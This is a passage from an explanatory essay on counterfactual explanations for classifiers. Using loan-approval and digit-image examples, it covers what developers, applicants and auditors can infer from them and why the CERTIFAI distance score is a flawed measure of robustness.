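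But a guarantee over all possible inputs must also cover static and forms that list 0.4 of a pet. Under such a guarantee, every sufficient reason for model B's rejection of the applicant on €29,000 must include her monthly pay. If the guarantee only has to cover correctly completed forms, her annual salary alone is a sufficient reason. People who disagree about whether an odd counterfactual explains anything may be disagreeing about which inputs an explanation should cover.

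In 2019, the method was practical only for very small problems. Ignatiev and colleagues tested it on networks that told 5s from 6s, using images whose pixels were either black or white. They let only 20 pixels vary in one image, a 5, and 7 in the other. The network was guaranteed to answer 5 if any one of the 20 pixels was black, so the only counterexample made all 20 white. Making them white presumably adds the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5, so the "adversarial" image may show a real 6.

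Twenty such pixels allow about a million images, but a full 784-pixel digit allows about 10^236. Each check by the solver is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The lists can also be very long. A rule that requires at least one item from each of 20 pairs has 20 minimal counterexamples but more than a million minimal reasons.

### What a developer, an applicant and an auditor can infer

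For a developer, the odd counterfactual is often the more useful one. The €52 answer shows that model B gives opposite weights to two figures that should agree, and the developer can merge the figures into one. With an image network, the repair depends on the cause. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect, protects specifically against bugs. It doesn't remove patterns that really predict the class. To remove those, the developer has to decide which patterns the model may use, and may lose some accuracy.

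An applicant is more likely to be misled. Freiesleben separates statements about what would change the model's output from statements about what would change the real outcome, and warns that people can mistake the first for advice. If an applicant hears that she was €52 short, the counterfactual shows only that the model would have approved a form with those exact entries. She will probably conclude that she is almost creditworthy and that a tiny raise would fix things, though neither follows from the counterfactual.

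The same answer could still help her contest the decision, because a bank would struggle to defend a model in which lower monthly pay improves her chances. A realistic counterfactual would give her better advice but make the decision harder to contest. One remedy, which Freiesleben attributes to Russell, is to provide several counterfactuals that change different features, so that at least some give her something to contest.

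An auditor can check that a counterfactual is true by submitting the altered form, but both of model B's answers would pass this check. The auditor also needs to know which distance the bank used, which changes it ruled out, and whether a generator shaped the result. The bank should also disclose whether it ran the search on the model in use or on a simpler stand-in, which Freiesleben warns may not be faithful to the original. If the auditor lacks these details, the bank could run model B and supply only answers that fit model A.

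It would help the auditor to ask for the nearest counterfactual of any kind as well as the nearest realistic one. For model B the first is 20 times closer, a gap large enough to need its own explanation. To find out whether a bug is responsible, the auditor could try the altered input on retrained copies of the model, if the bank will share its data and training procedure. With images, the auditor could instead test flipped and cropped versions of the altered input, which requires access only to the model's outputs, but loan forms have no obvious equivalent.

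### Can distance measure robustness?

If close counterfactuals can expose a fragile model, their average distance might serve as a measure of robustness. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh propose this in *CERTIFAI* (2019). Their score is

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

where c* is the counterfactual found for x and the average runs over inputs. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model. To compare models trained on different data, they divide the score by the typical distance between data points of the same class. The method needs only the model's predictions. It also treats every counterfactual as an adversarial example, on the grounds that it is a nearby point that changes the prediction.

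Freiesleben says that this won't work for tabular data but doesn't spell out why. His definitions suggest one reason, that a model may classify a nearby counterfactual correctly. Suppose people repay if they earn at least €29,000, and a bank has applicants on €28,000, €29,500 and €31,000. A model with its threshold at exactly €29,000 makes no mistakes, and its average distance is about €1,170. A model that approves everyone above €20,000 gets a much better score, with an average distance of €9,500, although it approves the applicant who will default. This problem is smaller with photographs, because a change too faint to see almost never alters what the picture shows.

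The search can also distort the score. *CERTIFAI* uses an evolutionary algorithm, which may miss the nearest counterfactual and make a model look more robust than it is. If the search accepts only realistic forms, models A and B get the same distance for the applicant on €29,000, and the score does not reflect the fault that an unrestricted search would find. An average also hides the people most at risk, since one applicant €10 from the threshold and another €20,000 from it have an average distance of about €10,000.

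Distance can still be useful for tabular data, and Freiesleben's verdict is too sweeping if it denies this. Under model B, a customer on €33,000 earns €3,000 more than she needs for approval, but overstating her monthly pay by €27 is enough to get her rejected. An error that small has no bearing on whether she can repay, so the short distance points to a defect in the model even before the true labels are known.
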